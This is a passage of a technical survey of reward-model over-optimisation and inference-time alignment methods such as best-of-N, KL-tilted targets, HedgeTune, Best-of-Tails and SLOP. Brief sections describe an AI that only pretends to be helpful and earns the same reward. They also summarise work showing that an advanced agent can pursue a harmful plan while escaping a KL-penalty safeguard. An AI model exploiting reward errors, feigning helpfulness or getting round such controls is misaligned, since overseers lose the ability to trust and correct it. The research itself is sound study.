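With the weaker reward model, best-of-N usually did worse than the base model, while the pessimistic method gave small gains. With the stronger reward model, pessimism had little to protect against and sometimes reduced the benefit, most clearly for Mistral 7B on GSM8K. In a close examination of one GSM8K question, ARMO-RM scored every wrong answer below the best correct ones, so best-of-N with a large N would always be right.

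The comparison favours the pessimistic method because its β was tuned and N was not. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well, and that many of the differences are not statistically significant. They attribute this to the benchmarks, which count every answer as either right or wrong. If the base model is right with probability p, restricting it to correct answers makes each of them 1/p times as likely. This ratio is the same for every correct answer, and best-of-N has its stronger guarantee when no answer has an unusually large ratio. Huang and colleagues expect a larger difference where quality varies more finely, for example when graders also check the proof.

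### Heavy-tailed reward errors

These bounds assume that rewards have a limited range. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards without an upper limit. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the modelled reward as the true reward plus an error, and show that the result depends on how often the error takes extreme values.

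A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability that a sample exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) as t grows. Under a power law, for example, this probability might be 1/t². If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, the average of exp(r/β), which is the normalizing constant Z, is infinite for every β, so the tilted target doesn't exist.

The KL-penalised objective then has no maximum, because a model can gain a large average reward for almost no penalty. Suppose a model copies the base model except that it gives a total probability of 10/t to responses with rewards above t. This adds about 10 or more to the average reward when t is large. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare such responses were:

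| Reward threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if the old probability was 1/t² | KL if the old probability was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the power law, the KL divergence from the base model shrinks towards zero as t grows, but with the exponential it stays near 10. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, the model can get an arbitrarily high modelled reward while its average true reward is no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They note that other models can also have high modelled reward, and that reinforcement learning may not find the ones that fail this way.

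Light-tailed errors do much less harm if they are independent of the true reward. The weight exp(r/β) splits into a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error. Because the two are independent, tilting by the error's factor doesn't change the distribution of true rewards, so the true reward improves exactly as it would with a perfect reward model. The error only adds to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case the average true reward can grow without limit as β approaches zero, if the true reward has no upper limit.

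The problem can also arise without a KL penalty. They analyse a method that, like rewind-and-repeat, accepts only responses above a reward threshold. If the reward model's errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold brings the average true reward back to the base model's level, because a very high score is more likely to come from one extreme error than from exceptional quality. The average true reward can keep rising if the errors are independent and have sufficiently light tails.

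Bounding the reward rules out the catastrophic case but not ordinary over-optimisation. The largest error in the four-response example is 8, so there is no heavy tail, but the true reward still falls because the error isn't independent of the response's quality, and the worst response has the highest score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward errors are probably not independent either.

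### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

Rewards cannot strictly be heavy-tailed when response length is capped, because they then have a maximum. They can still behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues looked for this behavior in two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha.

They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each reward model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B Chat. The OpenAssistant rewards on random tokens and the Starling rewards on Llama's text were both close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards on random tokens also had light tails, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text sampled from a base model.

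They also used an adversarial search to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. If the reward were heavy-tailed, the same KL divergence would allow a much larger increase in reward.

The evidence therefore suggests that the tails are light, but it is incomplete. The tests measured the tails of the reward, and we can only infer the tails of the error from those. A sample of 16,000 also provides little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000, and reinforcement learning can make much rarer ones common. The two reward models tested are from 2023 and may not represent later ones. Even if the tails are light, errors could still cluster among the highest scores, as they do in the example.

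### Choosing how strongly to follow the reward

Three other remedies keep the faulty reward model and adjust how a sampler uses its scores. They are HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues; the method that Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose; and the sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP) of *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. They need different amounts of information about the true reward:

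| Method | What it adjusts | True-reward data needed |
|---|---|---|
| InferenceTimePessimism | Strength of a χ² penalty | None to run, but some to tune β |
| HedgeTune | One setting of a sampler, usually for all prompts | Modelled and true rewards for the same set of responses |
| Best-of-Tails | Shape of the weights, separately for each prompt | None to estimate the tail, but some to validate the other settings |
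| SLOP | Weight of each model in a pool | True rewards for several responses to each of a few prompts, or reference answers to those prompts |

HedgeTune looks for the tilt strength beyond which the true reward stops rising. For the tilted target, the average true reward increases with 1/β as long as the true and modelled rewards have a positive covariance under the target at that β. In the example, the covariance reaches zero at β ≈ 2.8. HedgeTune first replaces each modelled reward with its percentile among the base model's responses. It then solves an equation similar to this zero-covariance condition to find N in best-of-N, β in soft best-of-N, or the mean number of draws in best-of-Poisson. The true rewards can come from a judge model that is too expensive to use on every response.

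Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt. They made the true reward equal to the modelled reward except among the highest scores, where the true reward fell as the modelled reward rose. When this mismatch affected only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N at roughly 50 or more draws.

A more realistic test used small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. A larger reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied both the labels and the "true" rewards. Where over-optimisation occurred, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen β reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline. Where the small model's scores always conflicted with AlpacaRM's, the best setting was to ignore them and use the base model. HedgeTune cannot correct a bad ranking,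 and its setting may no longer be suitable if the prompts or the base model change.

### Adjusting to each prompt

Best-of-Tails varies the penalty instead of using one for every prompt. Its penalty is the Tsallis divergence, a family with a parameter α that gives the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and a χ² divergence at α = 2. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it draws N responses and picks one with probability proportional to

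[1 + (α − 1) r/β]^(1/(α−1))

At β = 0.1, a response with reward 1 has 148 times the weight of one with reward 0.5 when α is close to 1. The ratio drops to 2.9 at α = 1.5 and 1.8 at α = 2.

To choose α, the method estimates how common rewards near the maximum are. It assumes that the share of responses with rewards within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ), and estimates κ from the highest rewards in the batch with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extremes. If κ is 0.1, only one response in ten billion is within 0.1 of the maximum. If κ is 5, 63% are. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, meaning that many responses have rewards near a fixed maximum, whereas *Catastrophic Goodhart* uses the term for rare rewards with no upper limit.

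Their analysis of an upper bound on regret supports using cautious, nearly linear weights when κ is large and exponential weights when it is small. They therefore set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where the constant κ₀ is the median κ across prompts in the main experiments. Exponential weights are more likely to pick out a good response when good responses are very rare. The method gives up some of that advantage when high scores are common, in exchange for protection against reward-model errors.

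In tests on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with up to 1,024 draws, the accuracy of best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically rose and then fell as the number of draws increased. The pessimistic baseline levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peak accuracy than that baseline and did not decline afterwards. Results on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, followed the same pattern.

The comparison with pessimism needs some caution because the paper's formula at α = 2 leaves out the adjustable λ that InferenceTimePessimism uses. Without λ, a reward of 1 gets at most twice the weight of a reward of 0.5, even as β approaches zero. InferenceTimePessimism has no such limit and concentrates on the highest rewards as β falls. If the experiments used the simplified formula for the baseline, the limit could explain part of the early levelling off.

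Best-of-Tails also estimates κ from modelled rewards alone. It would choose D equally often whether D's true reward was 4 or −4, so it can limit the damage from reward-model errors but not detect them. Hsu and colleagues add that the Hill estimator is noisy with fewer than 50 draws and that rewards with several separate peaks can distort its estimate.

### Combining several models

SLOP uses other models as a check on the reward. Its simplest version changes the weight of the base model as well as that of the reward:

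π(y) ∝ π0(y)^α exp(r(y)/β)

As in power sampling, values of the exponent α (unrelated to the α in Best-of-Tails) above 1 penalize improbable responses, even those with high rewards. In the example, α = 10 and β = 0.1 give B a probability of 84% and D only 1.5%, with an average true reward of 0.99. These settings raise the ordinary target at β = 1 to the tenth power, which widens B's lead over D because B is already more likely under that target. If the reward model had scored D at 5 instead of 4, the same settings would make D almost certain.

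The general version multiplies the distributions of several language models and exponentiated reward models, each raised to its own power. A model that is reliably wrong can be given a negative power, which reverses its ranking of responses. To sample from this product, the method draws candidates from one language model, gives each a weighted sum of the models' scores, corrects for having drawn them from that language model, and selects one as in soft best-of-N.

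*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* fits the powers by gradient ascent on the average true reward of candidate responses to a small set of calibration prompts. For mathematics, the correct answers to those prompts are enough to compute the true reward, because a program can check each candidate against them. An optional penalty keeps the powers from growing without limit.

The paper tests the method on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, by pairing a vision-language model with artificial rewards of varying accuracy. It also pools four language models on GSM8K. It reports that calibration makes the output more robust to reward errors while preserving performance.

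Pooling models helps most when they make different mistakes. The paper analyses questions with two possible answers, assuming that each model's evidence for the correct answer is normally distributed and equally reliable. If each model is right 69% of the time, ten independent models with suitable weights are right 94% of the time. If the correlation between their evidence is 0.5, ten models are right only 75% of the time, and adding more cannot raise this above 76%. Reward models trained on the same human comparisons may well share errors, in which case adding more would help little.

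## Is the reward-tilted distribution the right target?

Suppose instead that the reward model is right about every response and that sampling is exact. In the four-response example with its original rewards, D is then the best answer and A the worst. At β = 1, the target distribution gives D a probability of 21% and A a probability of 23%, so a user who asks one question is slightly more likely to get the worst answer than the best.

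Bayes' rule gives the posterior for a given prior, reward and β, but people still have to decide whether they want a sample from that posterior or the response with the highest reward.

### A posterior sample or the best response

Korbak and colleagues argue that a model should not produce only its highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect. In a later online debate with Korbak, one critic replied that the best action isn't random and that a model should pick whichever output looks best given what it knows. Another reader contrasted weather forecasting, where it makes sense to spread probability over several outcomes, with finding the shortest path through a maze, where only the shortest path will do.

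The critic said that if variety matters, it should be written into the reward. Suppose approach X solves a problem with probability 60% and approach Y with probability 30%, and the two never both work on the same problem. With one attempt, X is the best choice. With two independent attempts, choosing X two-thirds of the time and Y otherwise gives a 70% chance of success, compared with 60% for trying X twice. Randomness helps here, but a model that has its first attempt in context and is rewarded for solving the problem by the second can try X and then Y, which succeeds 90% of the time. On this view, the KL penalty is an aid to training. It keeps the model exploring and slows its changes so that the reward model can keep up.

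Korbak answered that human text may already reflect much of what people value. On this view, alignment consists of learning the distribution of human text and adjusting it slightly, and the reward model only has to be accurate on text close to what humans write. He added that a Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly.

This is a good argument for a penalty when the reward is doubtful, but it doesn't support the original claim about a perfect reward. If the reward already included everything people care about, including variety, there would be no reason to return A. Korbak thought the remaining disagreement was largely philosophical, about whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. He suggested that staying close to human text might be valuable in itself for a conversational system that serves as a store of human knowledge.

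Developers have mostly used the penalty as the critic describes. According to the RLHF Book, in the first paper to apply RLHF to language models, a controller adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence from the base model near a chosen target. It raised β when the divergence was too high and lowered it when the divergence was too low, by at most 2% per update. A β set this way depends on how far the model has drifted, so it can't measure the strength of any evidence, and the posterior it defines keeps changing during training. The book also shows a run with β = 0 on the open model OLMo-2-7B. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, which the book describes as healthy.

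### Staying close to a predictor

Another argument for the posterior applies even when the reward is good. A pretrained model predicts text. If alignment only conditions it on evidence, it still predicts text, but from situations in which that evidence holds. One can then try to work out what those situations are. Some safety researchers consider this important because a predictor of human text may be easier to understand than a system trained to maximise a score.

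*Conditioning Predictive Models* favours this approach but warns that feedback doesn't determine which condition the model ends up with. Training for helpfulness might condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI", but "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" would earn the same reward. The condition is clear if the reward is 1 whenever a cat is in a camera's view, but a reward for images that people find beautiful could correspond to a more beautiful world, an image that suits one rater's taste, or an image whose maker wants the rater's approval.

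The tilted target can't resolve this ambiguity. Suppose that under the base model, the author is ten times as likely to be a sincere helper as a pretender, and both write text that earns the same reward. The tilt multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the odds stay at ten to one for any β. Only a different base model or a reward that scores their text differently can change the odds.

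*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests a way to make the condition clearer. A person estimates the probability that a response has a specific property, and the reward is the logarithm of that estimate. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies each response's base probability by the estimate, as in the ordinary Bayes' rule.

A predictive base model may also be a weaker safeguard than it appears. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a KL penalty towards a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person doesn't reliably control an advanced agent.

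For example, suppose the predictor gives probability 0.001 to the hypothesis that, in a new situation, the trusted person would follow some harmful plan from then on. Its probability for any sequence of actions is at least 0.001 times the probability under that hypothesis. An agent that follows the plan therefore has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, however long the plan runs. At β = 0.1, the total penalty is at most 0.69 units of reward, while the reward from the plan may grow with every step.

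Cohen and colleagues prove their result with algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of computer programs. They acknowledge that current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but they fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice. Their theoretical alternative replaces the principle in the paper's title, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Read literally, this would rule out the harmful plan, because the trusted person very probably wouldn't follow it.

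### Does the target preserve variety?

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the base model's variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes a stronger claim. It proves that if the base model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum of the penalised objective, and concludes that the trained model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

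The proof is correct, but a positive probability can still be negligible. The four-response example shows how much this depends on β. The last column gives the effective number of responses, defined as the exponential of the distribution's entropy. It is 4 if all four responses are equally likely and 1 if one is certain.

| β | A | B | C | D | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 2.54 |
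| 2 | 0.425 | 0.350 | 0.173 | 0.052 | 3.28 |
| 1 | 0.228 | 0.310 | 0.253 | 0.208 | 3.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.131 | 0.794 | 1.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 1.02 |

A moderate tilt increases variety here because the best responses start out rare. At β = 0.25, every response still has a positive probability, but almost every sample is D.

Dividing the target's formula for one response by its formula for another shows what determines the balance between them:

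π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)] × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

When β is small, even trivial differences in reward have large effects. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 means that annotators prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.01, the same gap multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the model almost never gives the worse one.

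When two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the base model. Suppose a mathematics problem has two valid methods, which the base model uses in 20% and 0.2% of its attempts, and a program gives every correct solution a reward of 1. Under the target, the first method is still 100 times as common as the second, whatever the value of β. As β approaches zero, the first method's share of all responses approaches 99%.

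*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats mode collapse as a sign that trained models have departed from the Bayesian posterior. GX-Chen and colleagues' point that the target itself is often narrow weakens this inference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also says that some collapse might be good for safety, since a model that spreads its probability widely will often produce text that no human would write.

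If the target is too narrow, one fix is to change the reward. Adding β log(π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)) to the reward of the rarer response y₂ cancels the base model's preference for y₁. With the two methods and β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.46 for the second makes them equally common. However, giving every acceptable string such a bonus would also promote strange ones, such as a correct proof followed by irrelevant text, because the bonus goes to strings with low base probability, which are often poorly written.

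### Other targets

Instead of adjusting the reward, one can choose a different target. The table applies several rules to the four-response example:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tilt, β = 1 | 0.228 | 0.310 | 0.253 | 0.208 |
| Condition on a reward of at least 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Require half of all responses to start with v | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| Probability proportional to reward | 0 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 |
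| Penalty KL(π0‖π), β = 1 | 0.149 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.706 |

Hard conditioning, as in the chatbot that never swears, suits rules that allow no exceptions. Tilting by a reward of 0 or 1 gives the same target only as β approaches zero. For example, one GPT-2 sample in 2,000 mentions Paris. If mentioning Paris earns a reward of 1, the tilted target at β = 0.1 still omits it 8% of the time. Hard conditioning ignores how good each permitted response is, so in the table it returns C nine times as often as D. It also keeps any imbalance among the permitted responses.

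Khalifa and colleagues' moment constraints fix averages over all of the model's responses. In the third row, the condition determines how often responses start with v, and the base model determines everything else. Such a constraint can correct an imbalance directly, for example by requiring that 30% of correct solutions use the rarer method, but someone has to identify that method first.

The reward tilt is itself the solution to a moment constraint, here a fixed average reward. Of all distributions with an average reward of 1.65, the target at β = 1 is the closest to the base model in KL(π‖π0). A developer can therefore choose an average reward and let it determine β. This makes β easier to interpret, but the developer still has to decide how much reward is enough.

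Probability proportional to reward is a larger change. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames collapse on the goal of maximising average reward and argues that a KL penalty merely opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. Its remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it:

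E_π[r(o)/π(o)] − β KL(π‖π0)

Here o is an outcome. Rare successes then get more weight than common ones, and the penalty only has to balance reward-proportional behaviour against closeness to the base model.

Taken literally, the first term doesn't depend on the model, because averaging r(o)/π(o) over the model's outcomes gives the sum of all the rewards, whatever nonzero probabilities the model assigns. The method has the intended effect if each training update treats 1/π(o) as a fixed weight. The updates then increase Σ r(o) log π(o), which is highest when π(o) is proportional to r(o).

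Without the penalty, this target ignores the base model. That may be reasonable for a short list of possible final answers, but it would fail for whole texts. If each of 10⁴⁰⁰ meaningless strings had a reward of 0.001, together they would have nearly all the probability.

The last row of the table keeps the goal of high average reward but reverses the direction of the KL penalty. Both directions belong to a wider family, the f-divergences:

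D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(y) f(P(y)/Q(y))

The function f is convex and equals zero at 1. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives KL(P‖Q), and f(t) = −log t gives KL(Q‖P). As a penalty on the distance from π0, each choice produces its own target. The usual KL penalty gives exponential weights, and the χ² penalty gives linear ones. With the reversed penalty, the target is

π(y) = π0(y) × β/(λ − r(y))

where λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. This penalty is severe when a common response almost disappears but lenient when a rare one becomes common. At β = 0.1, A keeps a probability of 1.5%, compared with about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ under the exponential tilt. But D has 97%, so even a penalty that protects every response doesn't guarantee much variety.

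### Changing the approximation instead

A divergence can also measure how far a model is from a target chosen beforehand. In this role, replacing KL(π‖π*) with KL(π*‖π) leaves the target unchanged. If the network can represent π* exactly, both losses are minimized at π*. They give different results only when the network can't represent π* or training doesn't reach it.

When the approximation can't match the target exactly, the choice of divergence affects which errors remain. One compromise is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average and never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69. The narrow and broad approximations compared earlier each had an infinite KL divergence in one direction, but their Jensen–Shannon divergences are 0.12 and 0.22. The narrow approximation is therefore closer to the target by this measure.

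If a trained model's answers are too similar, changing the loss will help only if the target is more varied than the model. One can check this with importance sampling by adding up the weights of the draws for each kind of answer. If the weighted sample is varied, training caused the similarity, as it probably did in Khalifa and colleagues' positive-tone experiment, where two texts made up most of the output. If the weighted sample is also too similar, the reward or β needs to change. The check is unreliable when a few draws have most of the weight, which is common at small β.

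### Agents and luck

So far, the model has generated everything that comes after the prompt. When an agent searches the web, runs programs or talks to people, what happens next also depends on things it doesn't control. Korbak points out that the agent's policy is then a set of distributions, one for each situation, and that training may collapse each of them to a single best action. He adds that this collapse is arguably desirable for an agent.

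Outside events also change what the tilt should apply to. Suppose the safe and risky tokens in the earlier example are actions, with the same rewards and β = 0.5, but chance decides whether the risky action earns 4 or nothing. Tilting complete histories, including the outcome of the risky action, still gives that action a probability of 85%. It nearly always pays off in the tilted distribution, but the agent can't make that happen, so its actual average reward would be 0.65, compared with 1.2 for the base model.

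Korbak calls this an optimism bias. Levine's correction, which holds the environment's probabilities fixed, leads to different rules for the agent's choices and for chance events:

- At the agent's choices, V(s) = β log Σ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β).
- At chance events, Q(s, a) is the ordinary average of the reward plus V at the next state.

Here a is an action, s is everything that has happened so far, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in s. In this one-step choice, the agent weights each action by the exponential of its average reward divided by β, so it gambles 3.9% of the time and earns 1.94 on average. The average reward was the wrong score for a single response, because the model could make the good ending likely.

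Two methods that share a target for single responses can therefore have different targets for agents. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the agent's choices is optimized by the 3.9% policy, because it averages over chance before comparing actions. Fan's method of training on weighted base-model samples, applied directly to complete histories, would train the agent to gamble 85% of the time, because lucky histories would dominate the training data.

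Selecting among several attempts raises the same problem unless the attempts are real and the agent can keep the result. A programmer can let an agent try a repair in ten copies of a program and keep the copy that passes its tests, because any luck that helped the repair doesn't need to happen again. But a plan that went well in one of ten simulations may not go well again, and an agent can't send a customer the same email ten times and keep the best reply.

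Even the corrected rules assume that the agent knows how its environment behaves. An agent that has to learn this should sometimes take an action for the information it provides. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* shows that the usual inference-based approximation can perform poorly on very basic problems of this kind, but that a small modification gives algorithms that provably perform well. The paper connects these algorithms with Thompson sampling, which draws one possible environment from the agent's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in it.

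Training practice for agents has also moved away from targeting the posterior. Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to help learning, and that regularisation is returning as models use more tools. The newer regularisation limits drift from the distribution that generated the training samples, not from a fixed reference model. It can stabilise training, but on its own it does not define a posterior with the original base model as its prior.

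## What does sampling at inference time gain and lose against RLHF?

RLHF does its extra work once, in training, while a sampler does it on every prompt. Faria and Smith list four drawbacks of the training approach: fine-tuning a large model is expensive, many models' weights are private, one network has to serve all prompts, and one reward has to serve all users. The main sampling methods avoid these drawbacks to different degrees:

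| | RLHF or DPO | Best-of-N | SMC with learned twists | QAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work per prompt | None | N − 1 more responses, and scoring | Many partial responses, and twist values | About half a response and one score per step |
| Work that must run in sequence | One response | One response, then scoring | One response, with pauses to compare particles | Every step |
| Access to the base model | Weights | Finished responses | Continuations of a given text, sometimes token probabilities | Continuations of a given text |
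| If the reward changes | Train again | Replace the reward model | Retrain the twists or use more particles | Replace the reward model |
| If β changes | Train again | No β, but N can change | Retrain the twists or use more particles | Change one number |

### Cost per prompt

Faria and Smith estimate that the DPO training of Tülu 3 8B, on 271,000 preference pairs, took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 1.6 × 10¹⁰ for a model of this size, so a 300-token response takes 4.8 × 10¹². At 1,024 responses per prompt, sampling for about 3,600 prompts takes as much computation as the DPO training.

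The break-even point depends mostly on the number of responses. These figures subtract the one response that the trained model would also have to write:

| Responses per prompt | Prompts to break even, generation only | Prompts to break even if an 8B reward model scores every response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 million | 520,000 |
| 16 | 243,000 | 118,000 |
| 64 | 58,000 | 29,000 |
| 1,024 | 3,600 | 1,800 |

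QAlign takes less compute than generating and scoring 1,024 independent responses because each step rewrites, on average, only half of the response. The base model and the reward model can reuse most of their earlier computations for the text that stays. If this halves the compute for generation and scoring, the break-even point returns to about 3,600 prompts.

The estimate leaves out the computation needed to train a reward model, a step DPO doesn't require. Tülu 3's reward model learned from the same preference data as the DPO model. Training a network of similar size on the same pairs takes a comparable amount of computation, so a developer who has to train a reward model may use about as much as DPO would before sampling begins. Sampling therefore saves training computation mainly when a suitable reward model already exists or when one reward model can serve several language models. Compared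 with full RLHF, which also needs a reward model, sampling saves the reinforcement-learning stage.

Counting operations also understates the time sampling takes relative to training, because training processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, while generation produces them one by one and usually uses the hardware less efficiently.

The break-even point applies to users who would accept a single response from the trained model. In Faria and Smith's comparison, the DPO model also generated 1,024 responses per question, and QAlign scored slightly higher on average without needing DPO training. The comparison supports QAlign for users who would use that much compute on every question anyway, but it has little bearing on ordinary chatbot use.

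### Delay

Best-of-N can generate all its responses in parallel, given enough hardware. At 100 tokens per second, 1,024 responses of 300 tokens each would take 3 seconds, the same as a single response, plus the time to score them. QAlign has to finish each step before starting the next, so a chain of 1,024 responses generates about 154,000 tokens in sequence, which would take 26 minutes at the same speed. Faria and Smith acknowledge that more hardware cannot remove this delay. Running 32 shorter chains in parallel would cut the time to about a minute, but each chain would have only 32 steps to move away from its starting point.

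Sampling at inference time also delays the first word the user sees. A model trained with RLHF can stream its response, but best-of-N can't show anything until it has scored complete responses, and QAlign may still replace the opening on its last step. Token-level reweighting with a twist function avoids this delay because it never revises a token.

### One network for all prompts

According to Faria and Smith, fitting one network to all prompts necessarily makes the approximation worse for individual prompts. This is true only if the network can't represent the target for every prompt or if training doesn't find it. Suppose the target refuses one request 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, but the network can't distinguish between them. Its reverse KL is lowest when it refuses both half the time, which gives a divergence of 0.51 on each. A sampler that scores responses separately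 for each request doesn't have to use the same refusal rate for both.

On the other hand, a sampler doesn't carry over what it finds from one prompt to the next. If it needs 1,000 draws to find a good response to one prompt, it may need 1,000 more for a nearly identical one, whereas training a network on the first can improve its responses to both. Learned twists are a compromise. They carry information between prompts, and SMC then corrects some of their errors on the current prompt.

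### Changing the reward

When preferences change, best-of-N needs only a new reward model, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out, while trained methods need another training run. Soft best-of-N can apply a new β to responses it has already drawn by recalculating their weights. Different users can have different rewards, and someone with a private reward model can use it with another company's language model. However, QAlign needs an interface that can continue a partly written response, which some interfaces can't do.

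Keeping alignment outside the weights is a disadvantage for openly released models. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the sampler and get the base model's ordinary responses, whereas removing behaviour learned in training takes at least some effort.

RLHF has an advantage when the reward model is faulty, because developers can check what the trained model produces. Faria and Smith note that large projects generally alternate between training the language model and training the reward model, and that people compare the latest language model's responses in between. This keeps the language model from exploiting responses unlike any the reward model has seen, and makes the reward model more precise about promising responses.

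In the four-response example with an overrated D, annotators would see D in about one of every five responses from the target at β = 1, compared with one in 100 from the base model, so they could correct the reward model much sooner by looking at the target's responses. Developers could collect a sampler's outputs in the same way, and the corrected reward would take effect without retraining the language model. But each output would take many draws, and annotators can't correct the reward model while a sampler is working on a user's prompt.

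### Reaching responses that the base model rarely gives

The tilted target multiplies π0 by positive weights, so a response impossible under the base model stays impossible under both exact sampling and the RLHF optimum. Language models give almost every string some probability, so the practical limit is how rare a response can be before a method misses it. If the best response to a prompt has a one-in-a-million probability under the base model, 1,024 draws have a 0.1% chance of including it.

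Training can approach such a response in stages. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that the best of N draws from a best-of-N distribution has the same distribution as the best of N² draws from the original model. In the four-response example, best-of-2 gives A a probability of 0.60² = 0.36, and applying best-of-2 again gives 0.36² = 0.13, the same as best-of-4. If a network learned each stage perfectly, the one-in-a-million response would have a probability of 0.1% after ten rounds of best-of-2, 3% after 15 and 65% after 20, with each round comparing only two responses at a time.

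A real network learns from samples, and in the early rounds it would almost never see that response. It would have to generalise from moderately good responses, or from other prompts, to something better than anything it had sampled. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does this or mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do.

The power-sampling experiments provide evidence for both views. Karan and Du's sampling method nearly matched a GRPO-trained model on MATH500 without using any reward, and Zhang and colleagues traced most of the gain from training to a small share of token choices. Both results suggest that the base model already had much of the ability.

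But power sampling recovered only a small part of that gain in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so training seems to have added something missing from the base model's own probabilities.

Even where power sampling fails, a sampler with a reward might have found the trained model's solutions, so the failure doesn't show that the base model couldn't produce them. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' reward-guided sampler beat GRPO on MATH500 for two of three models. A more direct way to test whether training lets a model solve new problems is to give both models many attempts and count how many problems each solves at least once. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on each attempt, while a trained model has an 80% chance on 70 of them and never solves the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 2 on average and the trained model 56. With 256 attempts,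 the base model solves about 99 and the trained model 70.

A result like this would mean that training had narrowed the model's abilities while making it more reliable. If the trained model instead solved problems that the base model still missed after thousands of attempts, training would have added an ability that sampling could not practically supply. The power-sampling studies did not run this comparison on a large enough scale to show which is true. They support the narrower conclusion that reinforcement learning improves reliability on problems the base model can sometimes solve.

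### Is the KL penalty still in use?

Judging RLHF by its distance from π* assumes that RLHF aims at π*, which is true only if it includes a KL penalty towards a fixed base model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes this penalty as common practice. The experiments in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) include one and adjust β to keep the KL divergence near 0.1.

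These are research papers that use learned reward models, mostly for human preferences. Lambert notes that developers have often dropped the penalty for reasoning models. None of these three sources reports how many current systems use one. It is therefore reasonable to describe RLHF with a fixed penalty as approximate posterior inference, but that description may not fit a current model whose developer hasn't disclosed the training objective.

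Developers may also keep the penalty for reasons unrelated to Bayes' rule. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *InfAlign* that the penalty helps a model retain what it learned in supervised fine-tuning while it acquires new behaviour, and they prove a version of this for a simple class of models.

Evidence about deployed samplers is weaker still. Balashankar and colleagues write that people rarely use an aligned model without some further procedure at inference time. For best-of-N, they cite research papers, which do not show that any commercial assistant uses a reward model while answering. Sessa and colleagues document that released models, including Google's Gemma 1.1, used best-of-N, but only as a training target, so the trained models needed only one draw per response.

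### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

Best-of-N distillation trains a network to produce in one draw what best-of-N would select from N draws. The network's target is the best-of-N distribution instead of π*. Three papers from 2024 take this approach with different training objectives.

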